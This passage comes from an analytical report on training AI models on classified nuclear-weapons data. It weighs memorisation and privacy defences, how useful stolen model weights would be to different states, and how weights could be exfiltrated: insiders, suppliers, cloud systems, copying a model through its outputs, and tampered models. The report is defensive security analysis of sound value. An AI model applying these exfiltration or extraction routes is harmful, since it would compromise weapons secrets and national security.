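| VaultGemma-1B | 89% | 48% | 54% | 32% |

The noise usually interferes with learning most when data are scarce, because it has to be large enough to hide any one example, however many others there are. If each example pushes a weight by 0.1 units in the right direction and the noise is typically 100 units, a million examples push the weight by 100,000 units and the noise hardly matters, but a thousand examples push it by only 100 units, which is no more than the noise. The records of past nuclear tests are a dataset of about that size.

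Simulations are plentiful, so a laboratory could tolerate the noise that differential privacy adds when training a surrogate. But differential privacy hides only whether any one simulation was in the training set. The secret is the pattern common to all the simulations, which the surrogate must reproduce to work.

The guarantee is also weaker for repeated facts, because it covers one training example at a time and weakens with every copy. For 50 copies at an ε of 5, the effective ε is 250, and a factor of e²⁵⁰ gives no meaningful protection. Noor and colleagues recovered none of the secrets with 50 copies, which is encouraging, but that result depends on the attacks they tried and is not mathematically guaranteed. To restore the guarantee, a laboratory would have to treat all the documents about one device as a single example, which would leave it with even fewer examples.

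Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning, and they propose a method that preserves more of it. They split the data into two halves and train a reference model on one. While they train the main model on the other half, they penalise it whenever it assigns a much higher probability to a word than the reference model does. This reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of performance. It works because each secret in their tests appears in only one half. A design fact that recurs throughout an archive would appear in both halves, so both models would learn it and the penalty would not apply.

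They also point out that federated training, the method behind Chandler, doesn't avoid the problem, because the shared weights carry the memorised values.

### Retrieval compared with training

When a language model only looks up documents, as Terrier does, its weights contain none of the archive, and the risk lies in the surrounding system instead. A search index commonly contains passages from the documents or numerical summaries of them, so a leak of the index could be almost as bad as a leak of the archive.

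The logs may also hold secrets, because they can record users' questions, the passages the software found and the model's answers. A few months of questions from weapons designers would show which problems they were working on, information that might not be in any finished document. If a laboratory later fine-tuned the model on those logs to improve its answers, parts of the archive would enter the weights after all.

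Retrieval software can also limit results to what each user is cleared to see, as Terrier's must. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes a similar link between access and clearance, using NATO's levels as an example. All users of a fine-tuned model, by contrast, query the same weights. A laboratory could train a separate model for each level of access, but would then have more models to protect.

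The Defense Department is also considering letting companies train AI models on classified data. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, officials were discussing secure environments where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models. Until then, commercial models had answered questions about classified data but had not been trained on it. Training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Pentagon would first try the approach on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

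These precautions mostly concern the data during training, while the lasting risk is in the resulting weights. The news aggregator daily.dev's summary of the original report says that experts considered leaks to the public internet manageable, but worried more about the model revealing something, such as an agent's identity, to military users who weren't cleared for it. Warhead data would raise the same problem, since a cleared employee at a weapons laboratory still needs a reason to see a particular design. Warhead designs also stay sensitive for much longer than most battlefield reports, so a fact the model memorised could do harm for decades.

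It is unclear whether the Pentagon has started to train any model on classified data, but it has continued to adopt models that read such data. In May, it agreed to use AI from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others on its classified networks (Setty (2026), *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). It was also replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over how the military could use them. By September, an official told reporters that the replacement was about 90 per cent complete (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

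Changing suppliers is relatively simple when a model only reads documents, because the documents stay in place for a new model to read. If the old model had been trained on classified data, the department would have had to guard or destroy every copy of its weights, then train another company's model on the same data to regain the same abilities.

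## Would a stolen model bring another state closer to a bomb or a better one?

The value of a stolen model would depend on which state stole it. A state with no nuclear weapons usually lacks *fissile material*, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes, and no model can supply that. A state with a small arsenal has some material but few test results, and an American model might give it what the United States learned from hundreds of tests. An established nuclear power already has most of what it needs, and would mainly save time and gain intelligence about American warheads.

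| | No weapons | Small or new arsenal | Established power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Usually the biggest gap | Some, often scarce | Plenty |
| Test data | None | A handful of tests | Dozens or hundreds of tests |
| Weapons codes | Basic, unchecked | Checked against few tests | Mature |
| Skilled people | Few, without weapons experience | A small experienced group | Large laboratories |
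| Production | Mostly still to build | Working but limited | Established |

A stolen model could partly make up for missing test data, codes and expertise. It would do much less for material and production.

### The cost of a first bomb

Most of the money for a first bomb goes on the material. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, by the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.58 billion on Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium, and $74 million on Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Giving Los Alamos a finished design on its first day would have saved less than 5 per cent of the combined bill. Cutting the cost of the two production sites by 10 per cent would have saved twice as much. A later programme could spend less on material, because the Americans were in a hurry and built several kinds of plant at once, but design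 would probably still cost less than material.

A state can design a weapon while it produces the fissile material, so the slower task determines when it has a bomb. Suppose the material takes eight years and the design takes five. A stolen model that cut the design time to two years wouldn't give the state a bomb any sooner. If the state already had the material, the same model would save three years.

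Some states are closer to having fissile material than others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce it, have signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and have not built nuclear weapons. Design and manufacture would make up more of the remaining work for such a country, so a stolen model could matter more. But these countries have mostly refrained for political reasons, which the model wouldn't change.

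Experts consulted for the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also considered access to nuclear material the main bottleneck, ahead of hazardous knowledge. The forum, an association of AI companies, was asking about theft and sabotage at civilian sites, so their view is only indirect evidence about state programmes.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone, to test how much secret design knowledge mattered. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair later left. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research organisation that obtains declassified documents, the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away.

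By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, the three physicists had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred.

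These physicists, though, were in the top quarter of American PhDs in the subject, and they could use Livermore's computers. Frank doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded. Nobody built the device. According to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique of the design, but censors have blacked out so much of it that their objections are unclear.

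Even so, a stolen model that produced a plausible bomb design would save a beginner only a few person-years, because the three good physicists in the experiment produced one on paper in the 1960s. They thought their design was credible without a test, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, get much of their energy from fusion and are far harder to design. The United States has spent most of its testing and simulation time on them, so its models would contain knowledge that three clever outsiders could not work out in a library.

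### Skill that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that turning a design into a weapon depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill gained by practice that people can't fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their contrast with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files. A model's weights are stored in a computer file, so on this view a thief would get the explicit knowledge but would have to learn the tacit knowledge again.

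Their first piece of evidence is the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, recounts how the physicist Eugene Wigner warned a colleague not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too easy once the plutonium was available. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

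MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed dozens of American weapons scientists. The designers described their codes as approximations and said they relied on judgement developed by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, says it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people with that level of skill.

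Livermore's early years seem to give the argument only limited support. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's secret documents, and its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterward. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures don't show that it would have struggled to copy an existing weapon.

Some evidence suggests that tacit knowledge matters less. Overseas programmes had no such access, yet MacKenzie concedes that all their first tests up to the mid-1990s seem to have succeeded. North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell well short. The interviewees may also have exaggerated the role of judgement because it was a convenient argument against a test ban. Almost every foreign programme also had to produce its own fissile material, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The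 record best fits Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it.

### What happened to copied designs

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received the description in 1945 and decided that copying the bomb would be safer than using his own team's design. The first Soviet test came four years later, so the copy took slightly longer to build than the American bomb had. Khariton recalled that his staff still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

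Khariton had some reason to play down the spies' contribution, and for much of those four years the Soviet Union was building an entire nuclear industry. Fuchs's information clearly helped by giving Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had, which saved money and people. But they still had to do the work of building a bomb.

Britain is a useful comparison because it had the people as well as the knowledge. More than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory after the war, but the British bomb still took five years. The British also changed the design so that they could finish assembling the weapon in flight, for safety, and had to use mechanical calculators to work out the consequences.

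American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan the full design of a successfully tested warhead. Pakistan's engineers reportedly needed several years to master it. One official remarked that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis thinks the design did little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

Libya got the least from a copied design. It bought enrichment equipment and drawings of a warhead based on a Chinese design from the supplier network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and handed over the drawings without having built anything. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used what Khan was offering.

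The Soviet Union and Pakistan both slowly turned a copied design into a weapon. They could do so because they had industries and trained engineers who could fill the gaps in the documents. Libya also obtained a design, but it had neither and never built a weapon. A stolen model would probably follow the same pattern, unless it could do things that drawings can't.

### Could a model teach what a blueprint cannot?

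A blueprint records one set of design decisions, while a surrogate model can predict what happens if someone changes them. When the British altered the American design, they needed months of new calculations. A surrogate that covered the right range would have produced the results in seconds. An engineer whose part comes out slightly wrong could also use one to check whether the error matters, instead of remaking the part or arranging an experiment. A thief may therefore be able to learn more from a model than the espionage record suggests.

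The larger claim is that AI will replace tacit knowledge. Allison and Herzog write that language models may guide less experienced staff through weapons work, and that in the worst case advanced systems may rival whole design teams within a few years. Technology has replaced such skill before. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the method for copying DNA, which once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work but is now done by a machine.

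Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had plenty of money, a large technical workforce, computer programs relevant to weapons, and specialised equipment from companies across Europe and America. After about 15 years, it still hadn't produced a bomb when war interrupted it in 1991. MacKenzie quotes an assessment that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its reactor.

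Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, expects states to have similar trouble fitting new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because so many people already use it for ordinary work. They compare it to drones in Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. That answers the question of who will operate the AI, but a country with many language model users may still lack anyone with experience machining plutonium.

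Tacit knowledge includes designers' judgement and factory workers' practical skill, and AI probably helps more with the first. Designers need to know which calculations to trust and which faults matter. Much of that judgement may be recoverable from decades of reports, and NNSA plans a knowledge assistant to recover it for new recruits. The better the assistant teaches them, the more it would teach foreign beginners if it were stolen. Factory workers need manual skill and a feel for their machines, which the documents capture poorly. An assistant could suggest why a casting has cracked, and commercial models already give this kind of help in ordinary factories, but workers would still need the skill to pour another.

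### What commercial models already offer

A thief's gain also depends on what it could get without stealing. By late 2026, the best commercial models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can write and run physics simulations, read technical papers and help diagnose faulty equipment. Companies try to block questions about weapons, but a state could run an open-weight model, a few months behind the best, on its own computers, where no company could see or refuse its questions. Two or three physicists repeating Livermore's experiment today would have a great deal of help from such models.

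These models haven't learned from the classified data, which includes the records of American nuclear tests, the corrections scientists made to their codes afterwards, and what went wrong in American factories. A stolen model adds most to tasks that depend on that information and little to tasks that depend on general ability.

A laboratory's language model might be less capable in general than the newest open-weight one, since AI improves quickly and the laboratory may have started from an older model. Its value would lie in the classified facts it had memorized. A surrogate, by contrast, becomes more useful as commercial models improve, because an agent built on one can work out the surrogate's inputs, run searches on it and check for suspicious results. A state with few experts would then have both the American calculations and some of the skill to use them.

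Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, are more sceptical. They spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and summarised the likely effect of AI on nuclear weapons as "efficiency, not accessibility". In their view, someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. Their warnings about made-up answers matter less now that models have improved, but better models still can't use data they don't have.

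They expect advanced states to gain the most, because those states can train custom models on classified data while weaker ones will have to use public tools. Theft would change this, because a weaker state could acquire a model trained on data from a thousand nuclear tests that it could never have conducted itself.

### Can AI make the material easier to get?

For a state with no weapons, help with producing fissile material would be more useful than help with a warhead. Bajema and Zarka think AI could make enrichment, maintenance and supply chains more efficient, and could help a state obtain goods covertly. Allison and Herzog add that AI might help with reactor modelling and that 3D printing could make some parts that export controls now restrict. AI makes this work easier for competent engineers, but they still have to build the plant, supply it with uranium and run it for years, usually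 while other countries watch by satellite.

A model trained on warhead simulations would be of little use for producing fissile material. DOE's proposed AI agents for purifying plutonium would be more relevant, but only to a state that already had a reactor and spent fuel. General-purpose commercial models probably matter more than either, because enriching uranium and building reactors mostly involve ordinary engineering problems such as pumps, motors, corrosion and purchasing.

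Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model to explore whether such help would let more states work in secret. They give a score, P, to technologies that help a state build and hide a bomb, and another, D, to those that help others find it. The difference is their Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In 2025, P is 20 and D is 50, so the index is −30 and the detectors are well ahead. These are not measurements. Allison and Herzog chose them to reflect the common view that detection has a clear advantage today. P then follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

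P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g is the growth rate. In the "Limited AI" scenario, P initially doubles about every three years, roughly the pace at which 3D printing has spread. In "Disruptive AI" the doubling time is 25 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. In "Transformative AI" it is seven months, based on the growth of some AI abilities in 2025.

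Detection improves in jumps, because governments tend to pay for it after a crisis. D rises to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. Allison and Herzog compare this with a "moonshot", a large early investment that raises D to 62 after one year, 72 after three and 82 after six. The probability that others detect an attempt is:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(κ × RAI))

The constant κ sets how sharply the odds change with the index, and is 0.4, or 0.6 with the moonshot. Detection is almost certain when the detectors lead by 20 points, 55 per cent likely when the scores are equal, and close to the minimum of 10 per cent when the hiders lead by 20.

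Allison and Herzog assume an average of one secret attempt every 20 years, based on ten capable states that each have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in any year. They also run a version in which more states try when detection falls far behind, up to four times the normal rate. The results are the chances of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

| Scenario | Normal detection | Moonshot | Normal detection, more states try | Moonshot, more states try |
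|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

They conclude that better detection can contain the risk from moderate progress in AI but not from very fast progress, which would call for limits on the technology itself, such as controls on model weights, or efforts to reduce states' reasons to want a bomb.

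The second half of that conclusion follows largely from their inputs. P can rise to 120, but even the moonshot stops at 82, so the hiders are bound to get ahead if P grows fast. By their formulas, the hiders overtake normal detection after about 13 months in the fastest scenario, and the moonshot delays this by only four months. The encouraging result for Limited AI is also fragile, because P reaches 82 about four months after the ten-year simulation ends, and from then on the hiders would be ahead in that scenario too.

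Under the formula, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would cut the risk in the fastest scenarios by about 6 per cent. The risk there is proportional to the chance of escaping detection, which would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent. Allison and Herzog write that the change would halve the risk, which doesn't match the formula.

The growth rates are a bigger problem, because they describe computing, AI and 3D printing in general. General AI has improved at least as fast since 2025 as the fastest scenario assumes, but that doesn't mean hiding an enrichment plant has become easier at the same rate. The model also gives each attempt a single chance of detection, but a real programme lasts for years and could be caught in any of them. And it counts every undetected attempt equally, including those that would never produce a working bomb.

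Allison and Herzog acknowledge much of this. They present the index as an aid to thinking and describe several of their settings as "based on plausibility rather than precedent". It is most useful for showing which assumptions matter, such as how many more states would try to build a bomb if they thought they could hide the effort. It is of little use for assessing a stolen warhead model, which might raise P for the state that had it but wouldn't help to conceal a reactor.

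Theft would therefore bring most states without weapons only slightly closer to a bomb. The exception is a state that already has fissile material and good engineers. It could use the model to skip some experiments that other countries might have noticed, and might save a year or more.

### A state with a small or new arsenal

India, Pakistan and North Korea have the material, the factories and people who have built working weapons. Each has conducted only a handful of tests, so a model trained on data from more than 1,000 American tests would help make up for their lack of test data.

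Designers use tests to correct their codes. MacKenzie's interviewees said that nobody used a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests, and that they considered a yield prediction within 25 per cent pretty good. Dennis cites estimates that 10 to 30 per cent of American tests, or roughly 100 to 300 explosions, served to check the codes. No new nuclear power could repeat that programme without enormous expense and international attention. A surrogate model trained on the corrected codes would contain part of the benefit of those tests.

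States that already have atomic bombs might want smaller warheads for their missiles, more energy from the same amount of plutonium, or a hydrogen bomb. The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that explicit knowledge matters more at this stage. MacKenzie notes that three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the transition faster than it did, and concludes that tacit knowledge may matter most for a country's first weapon. If so, a model could help an existing nuclear state more than a beginner, even though the beginner has more to learn.

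The stolen surrogate still couldn't replace the missing tests, because a foreign weapon would differ from the designs in its training data in materials, manufacturing flaws and design choices. The new owner could copy an American design more closely, but would then face Pakistan's problem of learning to manufacture it. Or it could check the surrogate's predictions against its own past tests. A few matches would be encouraging, but they wouldn't prove that the surrogate would be right about something new.

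A state with no test results couldn't even make that check. It would have to trust the file, even though someone might have altered it before it was stolen. Dennis suggests that governments could sabotage equipment on its way to a secret programme. A model with a few wrong answers in it would be harder to spot than a faulty machine.

Swiss investigators also found digital design files from Khan's network on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with him. In 2008 David Albright, a physicist who studies secret nuclear programmes, reported that the files included plans for a smaller and more advanced warhead than the one in Libya's drawings. A smaller warhead would suit a state with missiles and some experience. The Swiss government had most of the files destroyed, then admitted that prosecutors still held copies of some.

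No public evidence shows that any state built a weapon from the Swiss files, so they are weak evidence of how useful a digital design is. But they do show how hard it is to get one back, because investigators could not establish how many copies existed or who had them. Inspectors could take away the drawings Libya handed over, but nobody could be sure of having found the last copy of a file. The same would be true of a model's weights.

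### An established nuclear power

Russia and China have material, factories, experienced laboratories and their own codes. They can train their own surrogates, and by Bajema and Zarka's reasoning they are among the states that gain most from AI whether or not they steal anything. They also have test results to check a stolen model against, so they could find its errors and perhaps retrain it on their own data. A stolen model would add proportionally less to their capability than to other states', but they could use almost all of what it offered.

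China has the stronger motive of the two. It conducted 45 nuclear tests, far fewer than the United States or the Soviet Union, and has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosions since 1996. American results could make its scientists more confident in designs they can't test.

The dispute over the Cox Report shows how hard it would be to measure the damage from a stolen model. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secrets about all of the most advanced American warheads, and that its stolen design information was on a par with the United States' own. American intelligence agencies agreed that China had spied and that this had probably speeded up its work on future weapons. But they couldn't establish whether China had obtained any complete design, or separate what it had stolen from what its scientists had worked out, read in journals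 or heard at conferences. They saw no newly deployed weapon that had resulted from the thefts. Later that year, a group of scholars at Stanford criticised the committee for factual errors and unjustified conclusions.

The agencies' account is more convincing than the committee's, because having information about a warhead isn't the same as being able to build one. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a capable laboratory can benefit from fragments of information. Learning that the Americans tried an approach and kept or abandoned it can save years of research without leaving an obvious trace in the finished weapon. A stolen surrogate model would let a laboratory learn this about thousands of approaches.

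An established nuclear power could also use the model to study American weapons. A surrogate or digital twin of a particular warhead would show how much margin it has and which conditions might make it fail, which could help the state design defences against it. The state could learn this without building a warhead, and the information would be useful even if its own warheads were just as good.

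## How could the weights leave the laboratories, and what protects them?

To use an American warhead model, another state would need someone to copy the weights off a guarded network. Nobody has publicly reported such a theft. But a Los Alamos scientist copied weapons codes onto portable tapes in the 1990s, two hard drives containing weapon details went missing from the scientist's division in 2000, and hackers got into some of NNSA's computers in 2025.

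### What fits in one file

A thief who wanted all of NNSA's warhead information would have to visit several sites and work through paper, film and old computer formats. An outsider would also struggle to tell which records matter. A model trained on this material is a single file, and training has already separated much of the important information from the rest.

According to *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh*, Wen Ho Lee, the scientist with the tapes, took 806 megabytes of data, equivalent to about 400,000 pages. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, puts the size of the largest commercial AI models' weights in the terabytes. The table compares these sizes with those of an invented surrogate model with 10 million weights, at four bytes each, and a language model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each. The copying times assume a slow connection of 1 megabyte a second.

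| File | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Small surrogate | 40 megabytes | 40 seconds |
| Lee's files | 806 megabytes | 13 minutes |
| Language model with 8 billion weights | 16 gigabytes | 4.4 hours |
| Largest commercial models | Terabytes | 12 days per terabyte |

A language model of this kind is therefore much smaller than the archive of scans and films its training data came from, but about 20 times larger than the files Lee took. The most sensitive computer files were already small enough to carry in 1993.

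The bigger change is that the thief needs less expertise and computing power afterwards. Stephen Younger, who headed the nuclear programmes at Los Alamos, testified that Lee's files could "change the global strategic balance" in the hands of someone who knew how to use them. That person would also have needed a suitable computer. A surrogate runs on an ordinary computer and gives answers in moments, and a language model can explain the archive to someone who has never seen it. With either, the thief would still have to check the answers and build the weapon.

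### Ways out

Someone with authorised access can copy the weights and carry them out without having to defeat the network's defences. RAND interviewed 32 security and AI specialists, who disagreed on how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

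Suppliers are harder to watch, because companies make the processors, write the software and maintain both. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had used foreign engineers, including some in China, to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for a decade. American "digital escorts" supervised them but often lacked the expertise to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft has since said it no longer uses engineers in China for this work. Any cloud operator's technicians could pose the same problem, although the systems in this case were not NNSA's weapons networks.

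An isolated network still has to take in commercial models, software updates and open data, and send out results. Reviewers can't tell what a file of weights contains by reading it, as they can with a report. Weights already move between laboratories. To train Chandler, the three weapons laboratories signed a memorandum covering data management and the transfer of weights, according to Sandia Lab News.

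A less obvious route is through an open model closely related to a classified one. A laboratory might train an open version of a physics model for universities and a classified version for weapons designers. Secrets would get into the open version if developers started from the classified weights to save time, or trained it to match the classified version's answers. Even if they avoided both mistakes, an open version that takes the same inputs as the classified one would show which quantities the designers thought worth varying.

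Finally, a model can reveal secrets to authorised users who aren't cleared to see them. A designer cleared for one warhead might ask about another and get an answer. Weapons sites already have this problem without AI. In August 2025, NNSA settled a case with Honeywell, which runs its Kansas City plant, after classified information reached staff who lacked authorisation or a need to know it. The Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025) doesn't describe the information or how it spread.

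A user who collects enough outputs can also train a rough copy of the model without access to the weights. RAND recommends limiting how many queries each user can make. That suits a language model, but engineers build surrogates so that they can query them a million times, and a tight limit would remove much of the benefit.

Some lessons are short enough for a person to memorize and carry out of a laboratory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI companies might protect their research methods, points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away. The same is true of a design rule that someone learned from a surrogate, and guarding the file would not stop that person from repeating it.

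### What has gone wrong before

Lee worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he marked classified files as unclassified, moved them to an open part of the laboratory's network, and copied them to tape using a colleague's computer in another division. In 1997 he made another tape, with newer test data. This was easier because the laboratory had begun letting scientists attach tape drives to its secure machines.

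Attorney General Reno and Freeh (2000) told senators in *Statement for the Record* that Lee had taken weapons codes, nuclear test results, data on materials, and files with the exact dimensions of American warheads, from early bombs to the newest. Some of the codes were in two versions, one for supercomputers and one for less powerful computers. The downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days.

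Investigators recovered three of the ten tapes. Seven were still missing when Reno and Freeh testified, and Lee had only just admitted, during plea negotiations, that he had made further copies. He later said he had destroyed them. The FBI interviewed more than 1,000 witnesses and found no direct evidence that he had passed anything to a foreign government. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement and then pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts against him. The judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

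People still disagree about how serious the loss was. Reno and Freeh insisted that all the information was classified as Secret or Confidential Restricted Data. Lee's experts argued that much of it was already public, though they had not examined the tapes. *China*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes the information as not classified at the time. The disagreement seems to come partly from the laboratory's provisional label for the files, "Protect as Restricted Data". The government raised their classification only after it discovered the copying. A newly trained model could easily end up in a similar position, as a large file that nobody has yet reviewed.

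Investigators could reconstruct Lee's transfers in detail because the network had logged them, but they did so only in 1999, after a search of his office found a list of the files. By then the files had been on the open network for more than five years, and an outsider with Lee's password could have reached them over the internet.

The next loss at Los Alamos was discovered on 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached. Two members of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear accidents and terrorism, went to collect the team's hard drives from a vault in X Division because of the fire and found that two were missing. The missing drives held diagrams and other details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. The two scientists did not tell their superiors for 24 days.

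The laboratory had no record of who took what out of the vault, and 26 people could enter it without restriction. Staff had apparently seen the drives in an inventory on 7 April, but Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000) reports that the FBI suspected an earlier date, in which case the inventory was wrong. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, where investigators had already searched.

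The FBI closed the case in January 2001 without learning who had moved the drives. It found no evidence of outside involvement or harm to national security, according to Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001). That is only partly reassuring, because the laboratory's director, John Browne, said that new restrictions made it impossible to copy the drives on site but admitted that someone could have copied them at home. The laboratory put six senior people on leave, including Younger, who had testified against Lee. It also began recording what left its vaults and installed handprint readers on them.

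In July 2025, outside attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, to enter the systems of hundreds of companies and government agencies over the internet. Microsoft blamed hackers working for the Chinese state. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) reported that NNSA was among the victims. DOE said it was "minimally impacted" and knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information.

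The hackers also reached the Kansas City plant, which makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American warheads, according to Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*. It is unclear whether Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals were responsible for that breach. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates it to 18 July, the day before Microsoft issued patches. A patch issued on 8 July had failed to keep the hackers out. ProPublica found that a team in China maintained the affected version of SharePoint, though nobody has shown that its engineers had any part in the attack.

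Of the three cases, the one outside attack apparently got no weapon secrets, while the two insider cases involved large amounts of them. Three cases are a small sample, and it would not include a spy who copied files undetected. Even so, they suggest that the network boundary protected better against outsiders than against staff.

### Isolated networks and the Amazon cloud

An *air-gapped* network has no connection to the internet or to less secure networks. In Lee's time, the secure and open parts of the Los Alamos system shared file storage, and staff could use a dedicated machine to move files from one to the other. With a true air gap, someone has to carry the file across, which leaves more chances to stop or record the transfer.

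Inside the network, need-to-know compartments limit what each cleared person can see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this separation the central principle for protecting valuable knowledge. If a complete secret exists in only a few places, most break-ins and disloyal employees will get only part of it. A model trained on data from many compartments combines those parts.

In June 2026 NNSA opened a cloud environment with Amazon Web Services for information up to Secret Restricted Data, the first cloud approved for such data across the whole agency. NNSA intends it to connect the laboratories, factories and other sites and give them common tools for design, simulation and data analysis, while keeping the existing boundaries between sites. Five months earlier, ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA explores pilot project with AWS for Genesis, fed spending site says* (2026) had reported a contract that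 sounds related, the "AWS Genesis Demonstrator". NNSA awarded the contract, worth up to $30.7 million, to Amazon without competition.

Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, explained the reasoning at an Amazon conference on the day of the announcement. He compared AI to a river, with industry in the middle, where the current is fastest. In his comparison, an agency that builds its own closed systems drifts towards the bank, and the systems are out of date by the time it finishes them. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government can no longer "set the pace" or wait five to seven years to buy technology.

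This fairly describes the drawback of isolation, since a laboratory that took years to approve each new model would always be using old ones. But the cloud lowers some risks and raises others. RAND recommends keeping all copies of a model's weights on a small number of monitored systems, which is easier in one cloud than at many sites with their own rules. A shared system also gives more people a path to the same files, and a fault in it could expose several sites at once. NNSA did not say in its announcement who administers the machines or holds the encryption keys, so it is unclear how much the agency has to trust Amazon's staff.

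### Do company partnerships make theft easier?

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that as sensitive data move among laboratories, companies, universities and cloud providers, some of those partners will have weaker security than others. A foreign intelligence service would attack the weakest partner and might never need to enter an NNSA network. Wentz gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has used stolen credentials and compromised cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

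Much AI work also happens in less restricted places, such as the computers where engineers prepare data or test training software. A hacker looking there for a company's commercial secrets might find information related to nuclear work. Wentz adds that such a break-in could look like spying on nuclear systems, even if the hacker was after something else. Fear of a severe American response might deter some attackers, but such a response could also turn an ordinary theft into an international crisis.

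The counter-argument is that a company's weak security can't expose classified weapons systems because they stay on separate networks. Wentz accepts that these systems are air-gapped but says they are "not immune" to attack. The SharePoint case supports the counter-argument because hackers entered NNSA's systems through a commercial product but, as far as anyone knows, didn't reach classified data.

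However, partnerships increase the traffic across the air gap. Each new version of a commercial model has to go in, and company engineers will want information sent out to help them fix faults. Incoming models create a risk of sabotage, since someone could have altered them beforehand, but the risk of losing secrets comes mostly from the information sent out.

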